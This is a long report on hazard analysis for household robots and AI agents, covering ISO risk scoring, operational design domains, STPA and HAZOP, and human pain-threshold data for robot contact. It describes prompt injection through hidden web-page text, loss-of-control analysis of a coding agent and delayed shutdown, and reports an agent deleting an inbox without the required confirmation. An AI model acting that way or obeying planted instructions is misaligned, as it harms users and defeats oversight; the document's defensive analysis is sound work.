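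Even without permission to delete, an agent that can edit a document can replace its contents with a blank page. The storage therefore also has to keep earlier versions where the agent cannot reach them, so that a lost photograph can be restored and its loss is only an inconvenience.

The confirmation step reduces the risk the least. It gives her a chance to notice that a medical letter is about to go to the wrong person, which changes A2 to A1 and lowers the index by one. A developer who also claimed O1, and an index of 3, on the grounds that confirmation makes the accident less likely would be counting the same measure twice. To lower the index to 2, the developer would have to reduce exposure or severity, most simply by blocking the agent's access to the folder of medical letters.

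Claude Duet, an existing product, asks for approval before payments and deletions. On this scoring, a spending cap and a way to recover deleted files would protect users better than approval alone.

### Money, absent people and attackers

The table looks tidy partly because of the new definitions. On ISO's own severity scale, an emptied savings account is not an injury. Even if an assessor rated it as a slight injury, the index could not exceed 2, and the developer would have no reason to act. The scope of ISO 13482 includes some property, but the 2019 risk graph grades severity only by injury.

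Other scales cover more kinds of harm. BS 8611, the British guide to ethical risk, lists 20 ethical hazards and risks under four headings, one of which is commercial and financial, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*. The four-grade scale in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) includes loss of assets alongside injury. Its top grade covers both death and "significant system or asset loss". Many people would object to grouping these, although ISO's S2 also groups a broken finger with a fatal accident. A developer who rewrites the scale has to decide how large a financial loss is as bad as a broken hip, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

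The harm from exposed private data is harder to grade than financial loss, because a leaked diagnosis may do no damage for years and then lead to someone losing a job. In the 2006 draft, ISO described its graph as suitable mostly for acute harm, and told assessors who used it for noise or posture to compare the result with a specialised tool. Developers of agents could likewise use a separate method for privacy.

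Avoidance raises a different problem, because the person harmed may not be the user. Suppose the agent forwards an email that contains the home address of the user's daughter. The daughter doesn't see the email leave and can't stop it. Unlike a visitor in the hallway who can see the robot coming, a third party to an agent's mistake is usually somewhere else, so the daughter's grade is A2 almost by definition. The confirmation step lets the user stop the email on her daughter's behalf, but only if she notices the address and thinks of it as private. A careful assessor would therefore score the hazard separately for the user and the daughter, and leave the daughter's index at 5.

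Occurrence is the least stable of the four elements. The factory draft rates it from experience. Failures within the past two years give O2. Failures every six months or less, or a similar accident at the plant within the past ten years, give O3. For an agent with a million users, a similar accident has nearly always happened to someone, so a literal reading would give O3 to almost every hazard.

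Attackers make past experience even less useful. An attacker can hide text in a web page that tells any agent reading it to forward the user's emails. If nobody has yet found a wording that works, the hazard is O1. Once someone publishes one, the hazard may be O3 the same day, although the product has not changed. Nobody deliberately alters the robot's ordinary hazards, such as a wet kitchen floor, to make it fail.

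A developer who can't estimate occurrence should assume the worst grade and look for measures that limit the damage. With S2, F2 and A2, the index in the table runs from 4 to 6 depending on occurrence, but with S1 it is only 1 or 2, whatever the occurrence grade. In the example, the part of the agent that reads web pages has no access to email, files or the card, so a planted instruction can do little damage.

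This separation is hard to maintain. The browsing part has to report what it found, and its report could contain the planted text. Users will also want the agent to fill in web forms with their names and addresses. Each such convenience moves the severity back towards S2.

### An operating domain for each deployment

The hardest problem is still the first step, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks for its developer to shorten.

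In a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposes restoring the missing limits with an "operational design domain", a term from automated driving for a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm, so its developer specifies the roads and weather it is designed for. Khlaaf argues that without such a description, the risks of general-purpose models have been "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have too many possible applications. Khlaaf's remedy is to define a domain for each intended use and assess its risks separately.

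Khlaaf suggests five categories for describing the domain. The entries below, for the invented agent, are again the author's.

| Category | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Paying household bills and ordering groceries |
| Users and other people involved | The owner, her daughter, staff at the supermarket and the utility companies |
| Vector (the routes and interfaces through which harm can arise) | The supermarket's website, and emails from the utility companies |
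| Protected characteristics | The owner's age and disability |
| Assets | £100 on a prepaid card, her address, her shopping history |

Assessors check the categories for hazards that arise from combinations of entries, such as the owner's age and the agent's interface. If the owner has poor eyesight and the confirmation message is in small type, she may be unable to read what she is approving when she confirms a payment. The earlier assessment relied on the confirmation step but did not include this hazard.

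The domain also reduces the risk from planted instructions, since the agent no longer opens arbitrary web pages. Some risk remains because anyone can put instructions in a product review on the supermarket's site. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings, but allows assessors to treat a security threat as a type of hazard. This seems the right approach for an agent, because a planted instruction is an attack on the agent that leads to harm to its user.

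Several later works take a similar view. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, hold that every safety case should describe where and under what constraints the system will operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also ties that claim to "a given context", and cites six decades of safety cases in industries including nuclear power and defence. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, applies operational design domains to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

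### What a domain costs in generality

The obvious objection is that people buy a general-purpose agent because they don't want to list their tasks in advance. An agent confined to groceries and four utility companies is little more than a shopping app. The assessments would also take a lot of work. Claude Duet's 6,000 or so connectors and plugins make about 18 million possible pairs, and many hazards come from a combination of two services. Belzile and colleagues' method called for questionnaires, interviews and site visits to assess one robot on one building site, and no developer will do that for every household.

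Khlaaf answers with a comparison to aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. On this view, it would be unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to assess a general model for every conceivable task. The underlying model can stay as general as before, because the domain only specifies the uses for which someone has assessed the risks.

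This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single certificate to cover everything an agent might do, but it is less convincing as a description of how people would use the product. A user can give an agent a different kind of task just by asking, whereas an airline can't turn a passenger jet into a crop duster that way. The limits will hold only if the software enforces them through permissions, such as a fixed list of websites and recipients.

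A more promising version would define the domain by what the agent can affect, without restricting its tasks. The agent could research any subject and draft any document, but it could spend no more than £100, write only to approved recipients and destroy nothing. Most of the measures in the worked example already have this form. A developer would assess a few dozen kinds of effect instead of millions of combinations, and the user would keep much of the agent's generality. Some harm would still be possible, because a bad answer about the user's medication can injure her even if the agent stays within these limits.

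Household robots have a milder form of the same problem. Ertle (2010), in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots*, considered it nearly impossible to foresee all the interactions between a robot and its environment at design time, and favoured protective measures that work while the robot is running. Ryan and McDermid note that an operating domain depends on human understanding of how conditions vary. An agent's domain will also leave things out, and the developer will need a way to detect when the agent has left that domain.

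Defining the domain well does not establish how likely each hazard is. Khlaaf does not try to estimate these likelihoods and treats the matter as an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The O2 occurrence grades in the agent's table are therefore guesses, and a developer would need test results or incident records to replace them.

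## Methods for finding hazards, and what they have found

Some robot accidents begin with something that nobody thought of when the team listed the hazards. Safety engineers therefore use methods that make them examine a design piece by piece. They examine its parts in failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), its intended steps or flows in HAZOP, and the commands that control it in STPA.

### One cup of tea, three methods

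Suppose a household robot hands its user a cup of tea. When a force sensor in the robot's wrist detects that she has taken hold of the cup, the gripper opens.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every part, write down how each could fail and work upwards to the effect on the whole system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which collects risk management strategies for systems built on language models, describes it as a bottom-up method. For example, a care robot might hand a user a cup of tea and open its gripper when a force sensor detects her pull. If the sensor sticks at zero, the gripper never opens, and she pulls until the tea spills. If the sensor reads too high, the gripper opens over her lap. A second sensor would help with both failures.

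**HAZOP**, short for "hazard and operability study", comes from the process industries, such as chemicals. A team combines each element of the design with a fixed set of guide words. In a chemical plant, combining "temperature" with "more" gives a temperature that is too high. In the handover, the element is "release the cup". "No" means that the robot never lets go, "early" means that it lets go before the person has a grip, and "as well as" means that it lets go and also swings its arm back into the cup. The guide words are only prompts, and the team still has to work out the causes and consequences.

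**STPA.** Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis rests on a different idea of how accidents happen. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, summarise it, most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and poor control among parts that each work as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command they consider four possibilities:

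- nobody gives the command when it is needed
- a controller gives it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Suppose the user's sleeve catches on the cup. The sensor registers a pull, the gripper opens as programmed, and the tea falls. No part has failed, so an FMEA might have no row for this accident. An analyst using STPA would classify the release as a command given at a harmful time, and could require the robot to detect a steady grip on the cup for half a second before letting go. A HAZOP team could find the same accident by applying the guide word "early" to the release, so the methods overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest.

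### HAZOP on three robots

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, reports the fullest figures on what a hazard analysis of a robot involves. HAZOP-UML applies guide words to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software. Some diagrams list the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task, and others show the messages and physical contacts between the person and the robot.

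One of the robots, MIRAS, is a motorised walking frame that helps people in care homes to stand up, walk and sit down. The standing-up task has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and then down again. When the guide word "no" is applied to this condition, the battery is too low but the robot starts anyway and stops halfway, and the patient loses her balance. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and using only the lower end of the charge estimate. When the guide word is "other than", the battery has enough charge but the robot wrongly detects a low charge and doesn't start, which merely confuses the patient.

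The other two robots, from the PHRIENDS and SAPHARI projects, were mobile, had arms, and worked beside people in factories. In each project, one analyst did most of the analysis, a colleague revised it, and specialists in robotics and other fields checked the results. The figures below combine the analyses of conditions and messages.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
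| Deviations given a concrete meaning | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, which is little effort for a product that will physically support frail people. But the share of deviations that the analyst found meaningful ranged from 45% in PHRIENDS to 6% in SAPHARI, although Guiochet considers the three systems about equally complex. Differences between the analysts probably explain some of that gap.

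For MIRAS, Guiochet also compared the result with an earlier workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts had listed hazards without guide words. They had found six of the 16 hazards and none that HAZOP missed. The ten found only with HAZOP included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is good evidence that guide words help, but weaker evidence that there were only 16 hazards, because the method deliberately excludes ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, and the diagrams do not record conditions such as poor lighting.

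### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP, to analyse MammoBot. This two-armed research prototype supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, because radiographers cannot hold them while exposed to the radiation.

The team worked with radiographers, roboticists and a spinal injuries charity to map the procedure as eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then applied SHARD's five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) and used STPA to look for mistakes by the people involved. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable, or a patient might move away before the arms have returned to a safe position. The team also listed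 seven mistakes that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much.

The analysis changed all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. The first requirement originally was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands within one second. A quick response is dangerous if the command comes too early, so under the revised requirement the robot must wait until the patient is ready and her posture is valid, and the one-second limit applies only after that. One of the new requirements is that no single user action can start the arms or the X-ray.

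Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken components. This fits Leveson's view of accidents, but it isn't a fair comparison of the methods, since the team used STPA only for human errors and SHARD for technical faults. No hospital had deployed the robot, so they worked from a model of the procedure and expert opinion. Later tests would be needed to establish whether the 27 requirements make patients safer.

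### Letting an algorithm play the careless worker

All of these methods depend on what an analyst can imagine. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, used a search algorithm to do part of the analyst's work. They put a virtual worker into a simulated factory cell and rewarded the algorithm whenever the worker touched a robot moving fast enough to exceed the permitted collision force.

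The virtual worker chooses one of 36 combinations of walking and bending every fifth of a second, for eight turns. That allows about 2.8 trillion sequences, far too many to simulate. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, tries some of them, records which led towards danger and concentrates on those.

Colleagues who had not developed the method built six workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stepped on it, but the mat was so narrow that a worker could walk round it and reach in from the side. Each run could try up to 320 sequences. The algorithm missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, and random search missed it in seven. In the run where the algorithm failed, it had settled on a milder collision and stopped searching for a worse one.

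This is a rare test in which the right answer was known beforehand, so the miss rate is informative. The test was also fairly easy, since a virtual worker moving at random found the flaw in 53 of 60 runs.

A second study by the same team, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021), simulated a worker who performs work steps in the wrong order. Four possible actions and six steps give 4,096 sequences. Removing impossible ones, such as those where the worker puts down a part before picking it up, left 266. The algorithm first simulated sequences close to the normal routine, then varied details such as walking speed in the riskiest ones. With 500 simulations, it found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with about 27 for random search. With 300 simulations, both methods found about 17, although the mistakes the algorithm found were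 somewhat closer to normal work.

Huck and colleagues stress that their approach can reveal a violation but cannot prove that a workplace is safe. A person also has to decide whether each simulated accident could really happen.

A developer could apply the same idea to a software agent, with an algorithm that generates awkward requests, emails and web pages instead of body movements. But the factory simulations assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human behaviour. An agent built on a language model may handle an email correctly nine times and badly the tenth, so the developer would have to repeat every promising case many times.

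### Hazard analyses of software agents

Published analyses of agents are recent, and most use STPA. The earlier *From Silos to Systems* (2024) used three case studies, including one of an algorithm for setting insulin doses, to develop guidance for applying STPA to AI systems.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example involving an agent. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar using three tools, which list events, change events and send email. The analysts asked what the user and the other people at her meetings value, and turned each value into a possible loss. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails her colleagues to explain why, which reveals the appointment to them even though all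 three tools worked correctly.

The team derived two rules from this. The agent must not send anyone other people's private event details, and it must email every attendee after each change. They wrote the rules in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none within the length limits that such a check needs, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee covers a model of the agent and assumes that somebody has correctly labelled the appointment as private. The team had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

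Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Their System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) had three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe command was a shutdown order that arrives after the damage has happened. The order could be late because the safety team recognised the danger in time but waited for approval, or because the warning sat in a queue. An inspector who checked only that the company had a shutdown command would miss both causes of delay.

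Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, a method for finding accidents that build up from ordinary variation in how people work. With it, they found that because code reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. They also found that when the company switches to a new model, the monitoring may still suit the old one.

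Two other analyses examine systems further from consumer products. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, demonstrated their STPA-based method on agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. Tetteh and colleagues analysed their own tool, which uses language models to carry out STPA. They found hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a doctored system description steering the analysis. They turned the results into 29 rules for the tool. The 21 rules that govern its written analysis raised its average safety score by 79% on adversarial prompts that had not been used to write the rules.

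*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. Its "AI-FMEA" links failures to their causes, warning signs and controls, and adds planning and action failures for agents. This suits faults such as a tool that times out or a supplier that changes its interface. But *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which examined 385 faults from 40 software repositories, found that failures in these systems rarely stay within one component. An engineer who checks an agent part by part would have to trace most faults into other parts.

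### A rough check against a deleted inbox

None of the four teams that used STPA on agents reports comparing its list of hazards with later incidents. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice.

OpenClaw is an agent that can use the files, messages and browser on a person's computer. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) quotes Meta's director of AI alignment on a well-known incident in which the director told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete an entire inbox. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the agent's software had compressed its working memory and dropped the safety instructions without warning.

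Doshi and colleagues had named the deletion of important events as a risk for their calendar agent, so the type of loss was foreseeable. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) likewise includes deleted messages under "harmful misoperation", which a vague goal or missing information can cause without an attacker. The cause is harder to foresee, because an FMEA would have found it only if someone had given memory compression its own row and listed losing an instruction as a way it could fail.

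An analyst using STPA may not need to guess the cause of a failure, because "The agent deletes messages without confirmation" is an unsafe command whatever the cause. Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to check each command before it runs. Such a check would probably have saved the inbox even though the agent had lost its instructions. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and a fair test would need a list of unsafe commands written before the incident.

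### Can an analyst list what an agent will do?

The main argument for using STPA on agents is that the analyst needs no catalogue of the ways a model can fail, and the inbox case supports this. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA aside because it deals with individual component failures, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent. Every component may have worked in both the leaked appointment and the late shutdown order hazards.

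Sceptics reply that an analyst cannot list the actions of an agent that writes its own plans. Doshi and colleagues, who use the method themselves, partly agree. They chose a calendar agent because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements.

The worker in the factory simulation had four possible actions, which made 4,096 sequences of six steps. An STPA of the same actions needs only 16 questions, because the analyst asks four questions about each command instead of going through the plans. The calendar agent's three tools need 12. In this sense the sceptics are wrong, since an analyst can analyse an agent's commands without predicting its plans.

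However, one of the four questions is when a command would be harmful, and the answer depends on the situation. Doshi and colleagues could answer it for "send email" because a calendar agent handles only a few kinds of information. A general-purpose agent might email a medical letter, a password or a draft resignation. Although the analyst no longer has to list plans, they still have to list situations, and there is no obvious limit to how many there are.

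Broad tools make this worse. Some agents can run any command on a computer or click on anything in a browser. "Run a command" then counts as one action with four questions. Since running a command could almost always be harmful, the table would be full and nearly useless.

Defining an agent's limits by its effects, as in the risk assessment, would help here too, but only if software outside the agent can recognise and block each effect. That is simple when all payments go through one card, but much harder when a short program can delete a file in a dozen ways. The dispute is therefore largely about how developers design permissions. STPA looks useful for agents with a few narrow tools and for general-purpose agents whose serious effects all pass through a few checkpoints. The sceptics seem to be right about agents with free use of a computer.

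HAZOP is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, because the agent decides on the steps only after the analysis is over. Its guide words may still be useful. Guiochet's list includes a set for who receives a message, which the PHRIENDS analyst never used because that project involved one robot and one person. For an agent that sends email, these would be among the first to try. "Other than" describes a message sent to the wrong recipient, and "as well as" describes one sent to the right recipient and also to someone who should not have seen it.

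### Nobody knows what is missing

Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard, and no number of entries in a table can show that a list is complete. Tetteh and colleagues come closest to claiming completeness. Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and a language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. They call this "completeness by construction". It guarantees only that the tool skips no combination in its own description of the system, which a language model also writes. If that description omits the company that updates the agent's software, the analysis will not include unsafe updates. The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, but these counts do not show how many it missed.

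Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw the system differently and find other hazards. They think the methods let others inspect an analyst's judgements but do not eliminate the need for judgement. They declined to rank their hazards because nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say how often each one occurs.

Developers could learn more about what their hazard lists miss, with little effort, by dating each list before release and then recording, for each incident, whether the list already included the hazard that caused it. If it did, the safeguard was too weak or nobody had built one. If it did not, the analysts had probably left something out of their description of the system, and they should look for other hazards they missed because of the same omission.

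## Measured limits on contact between people and robots

A team that lists "the arm hits someone" as a hazard still has to decide how hard a blow is acceptable. To find limits for collisions and pinches, researchers have pressed and struck volunteers until it hurt. Engineers who install factory robots convert the results into speed limits. This is the most quantitative part of robot safety, and probably the hardest to copy for software.

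### Four ways to share a workspace

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's four methods of collaboration.

| Method | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Stands still while a person is in the shared space |
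| Hand guiding | Moves as a person steers it by hand |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Keeps its distance, and slows or stops as a person approaches |
| Power and force limiting | May touch a person, but only below set limits on force and pressure |

ISO has since moved most of this material into its main standard for factory installations, ISO 10218-2. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), does not use the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, which includes the workpiece, the program and the equipment around the robot. A light, rounded arm may be harmless carrying a sponge but dangerous carrying a screwdriver. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) warns that people who believe such arms are inherently safe may neglect other protection. The same reasoning supports Khlaaf's view that assessors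 should judge an AI model in a particular use.

According to IBF Solutions, which publishes guidance on machinery safety, the 2025 edition includes only three types of collaboration. The monitored stop is no longer one of them, and ISO now includes a "monitored standstill" among the general safety functions.

ISO made the annex on separation distance mandatory but the annex on contact limits only informative. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits have not changed since 2016.

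### The Mainz pain study

Many of the pressure limits come from a study that the University of Mainz completed in October 2014 for DGUV, the German social accident insurance. The team tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. It tested 29 points on each body, in three rounds. A jig held each volunteer still, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. A machine pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force, and the volunteers pushed a button when it began to hurt.

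Thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons (N), with 10th and 90th percentiles of 9 N and 26 N. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 35 N and 102 N. Two healthy adults could therefore differ by a factor of three at the same spot. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age had only a small effect.

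The procedure caused only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds were a safe limit for clamping and squeezing healthy people, but warned that the results could not readily be applied to sick people.

Pain is a useful limit because it normally comes before injury. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain. Some margin is necessary because ISO set the pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, where three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain. A robot that complies with the limits can still cause slight pain, although it should rarely injure people.

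The Mainz team studied only slow pressing, but a moving robot usually strikes first and then presses. For contact shorter than half a second, ISO generally allows twice the force or pressure it allows for longer contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. These impact limits came from literature surveys. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, described most of the limits in the specification as provisional, because no complete set of verified values existed when ISO published it.

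Several teams have since collected more data:

- Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 sites.
- Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men.
- Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, studied impacts by swinging a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men.

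The pendulum started at 0.8 m/s and went 0.1 m/s faster each time until the volunteer reported pain or it reached 2 m/s. On average, the force peaked within about 30 to 40 milliseconds. A narrow edge typically hurt at a lower force than a broad cylinder, and the team doubted that a single limit for each body part could cover robots of every shape. The team saw reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

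### From a force to a speed

A robot has very little time to react once a collision begins, so engineers convert the force limit into a limit on its speed before contact. Zanella and colleagues derive this speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring that represents the soft tissue. The robot has mass m<sub>R</sub> and speed v, the body part has mass m<sub>H</sub> and is at rest, and the tissue has stiffness k.

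1. The tissue compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. At the deepest compression both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m<sub>R</sub>v / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>).
2. By that moment the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m<sub>R</sub>m<sub>H</sub> / (m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>). This "reduced mass" is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.
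3. If no energy has gone elsewhere, the tissue now stores all of it. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F² / 2k gives **v = F / √(μk)**.

If F is the highest force the body part should bear, v is the highest speed at which the robot may hit it. This speed limit is the same whether or not the robot then bounces off, because the force peaks before any rebound.

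ISO calculates m<sub>R</sub> by adding the mass of the robot's load to half the mass of its moving parts. For the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.545 kg with nothing attached to the wrist. The force limits, stiffnesses and body masses below are ISO values listed by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi. The speeds are calculated from the formula.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
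| Force limit for sustained contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass with the Panda | 0.54 kg | 4.87 kg |
| Permitted speed at 140 N | 0.69 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Permitted speed at 280 N (brief contact) | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Permitted speed at 140 N if the body part cannot move | 0.22 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

For the hand, the calculation at 140 N is 140 / √(0.54 × 75,000), with the stiffness in newtons per metre.

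The robot may approach the hand almost twice as fast as the chest, although the force limit is 140 N for both. The chest is softer and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches that limit. But it is heavy and hardly moves, so at any given speed it has to absorb nine times as much energy as the hand, which the robot knocks aside.

The last row reverses the order. A hand trapped against a table cannot move away, so it counts as infinitely heavy in the formula, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full mass. The permitted speed then falls from 0.69 to 0.22 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still assumes that the body part can recoil. They conclude that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk to a trapped person, and the hand is among the body parts with the largest discrepancies. The lower speed seems the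 sensible limit for a robot that works around kitchen counters and door frames.

A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit must move as if it will hit the most sensitive part, usually the face. The force limit for the face is 65 N, with no allowance for brief contact, so the Panda could move at only about 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person's head might be trapped. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could move more than ten times as fast if it could reliably detect less sensitive body parts and confirm that they would not be trapped.

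The formula also gives a rough check on the 150 kg household robot from the earlier risk assessment, which slowed to 0.25 m/s near people. The case considered here is a collision with the shins of someone standing. ISO gives the lower leg a stiffness of 60 N/mm and a limit of 130 N, or 260 N for brief contact. It counts the person's full 75 kg, because a leg that bears weight cannot swing away. If the whole robot acts as one rigid mass, the reduced mass is 50 kg and the 260 N limit permits a speed of 0.15 m/s. At 0.25 m/s the force would reach about 430 N.

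On the same assumptions, a padded cover that compresses by about 8 mm under 260 N would bring the force at 0.25 m/s down to the limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) offers some support for this kind of calculation. It compares ISO's predictions with measured collisions of two robot arms and finds that a version of the formula that includes the softness of the skin is generally more accurate for padded robots.

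### How far to trust the formula

ISO's model simplifies tissue to a spring and a robot arm to a single fixed mass. But the arm's effective mass depends on how its joints are bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues find that ISO's fixed mass usually gives a lower speed limit than a calculation for the actual posture, but in some postures it gives a higher one, which could be unsafe.

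Contact size is a bigger problem. If pressure causes the pain, spreading a force over twice the area should allow twice the force. Zanella and colleagues use this relation to argue that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. Lucas and colleagues tested contact size directly, using three square metal probes on the arms and hands of 11 men. The figures below are the mean forces that caused pain just above the elbow.

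| Probe | Area | Force at which pain began |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 mm | 0.5 cm² | 20 N |
| 14 × 14 mm | 2.0 cm² | 64 N |
| 24 × 24 mm | 5.8 cm² | 32 N |

The force needed to cause pain rose with area roughly as expected from the smallest probe to the middle one. If the pattern had continued, the largest probe would have needed nearly 190 N, but it hurt at 32 N. The middle probe needed the most force at all six sites. Lucas and colleagues think a larger probe may load deeper tissue, though they have not established the mechanism. The study had 11 subjects and used a hand-cranked machine, so it is far from refuting the expected relationship between force and area, but a designer should be wary of raising a speed limit just because the robot has a broader surface.

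### Keeping a distance instead

Speed and separation monitoring avoids the question of pain by stopping the robot before it reaches anyone. The minimum distance is the sum of:

- how far the person can walk while the robot notices them and comes to a halt
- how far the robot travels before it starts to brake
- how far it travels while braking
- an allowance for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them
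- allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

Machinery standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. In this example, a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s (the robot's figures and the allowances are invented). The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time, while the robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during it. With 0.10 m added for reach and 0.10 m for measurement errors, the required separation is 1.09 m.

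More than half of that distance comes from the person's movement. At 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, the robot stops sooner, the person has less time to walk into it, and the total falls to about 0.69 m.

The calculation requires only speeds, times and measurement errors, which engineers can check on the machine, and no injury data. It suits factories better than homes. The robot in the example could never pass anyone in a hallway a metre wide, and no robot can hand someone a cup of tea from a metre away. Household robots will have to rely on contact limits for at least part of their work.

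### People the limits leave out

The people most likely to need a care robot are largely missing from the data. The Mainz volunteers were healthy and no older than 66. The later studies by Park, Han, Lucas and their colleagues tested only men. Han and colleagues' impact tests excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma, heart disease or a disorder of the muscles or skeleton, among other conditions. These exclusions protected the volunteers, and an ethics board would rightly have insisted on many of them, but an 80-year-old who lives with a robot may well have several of these conditions.

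The evidence on age is mixed. DGUV reported a minor effect among people of working age, while Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people felt pain at lower pressures. Pain may also be a worse guide to injury in old age. Someone with brittle bones or thin skin could have much less than a threefold margin between pain and injury, and a painless push can still make a frail person fall.

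ISO's factory standard assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, and excludes consumer products, service robots and any place that the public or non-working adults can enter. No agreed impact data were available when ISO drafted its 2014 personal care standard. The 2024 draft of the second edition has clauses on collisions and on physical contact during interaction, but none of its annexes is a table of contact limits.

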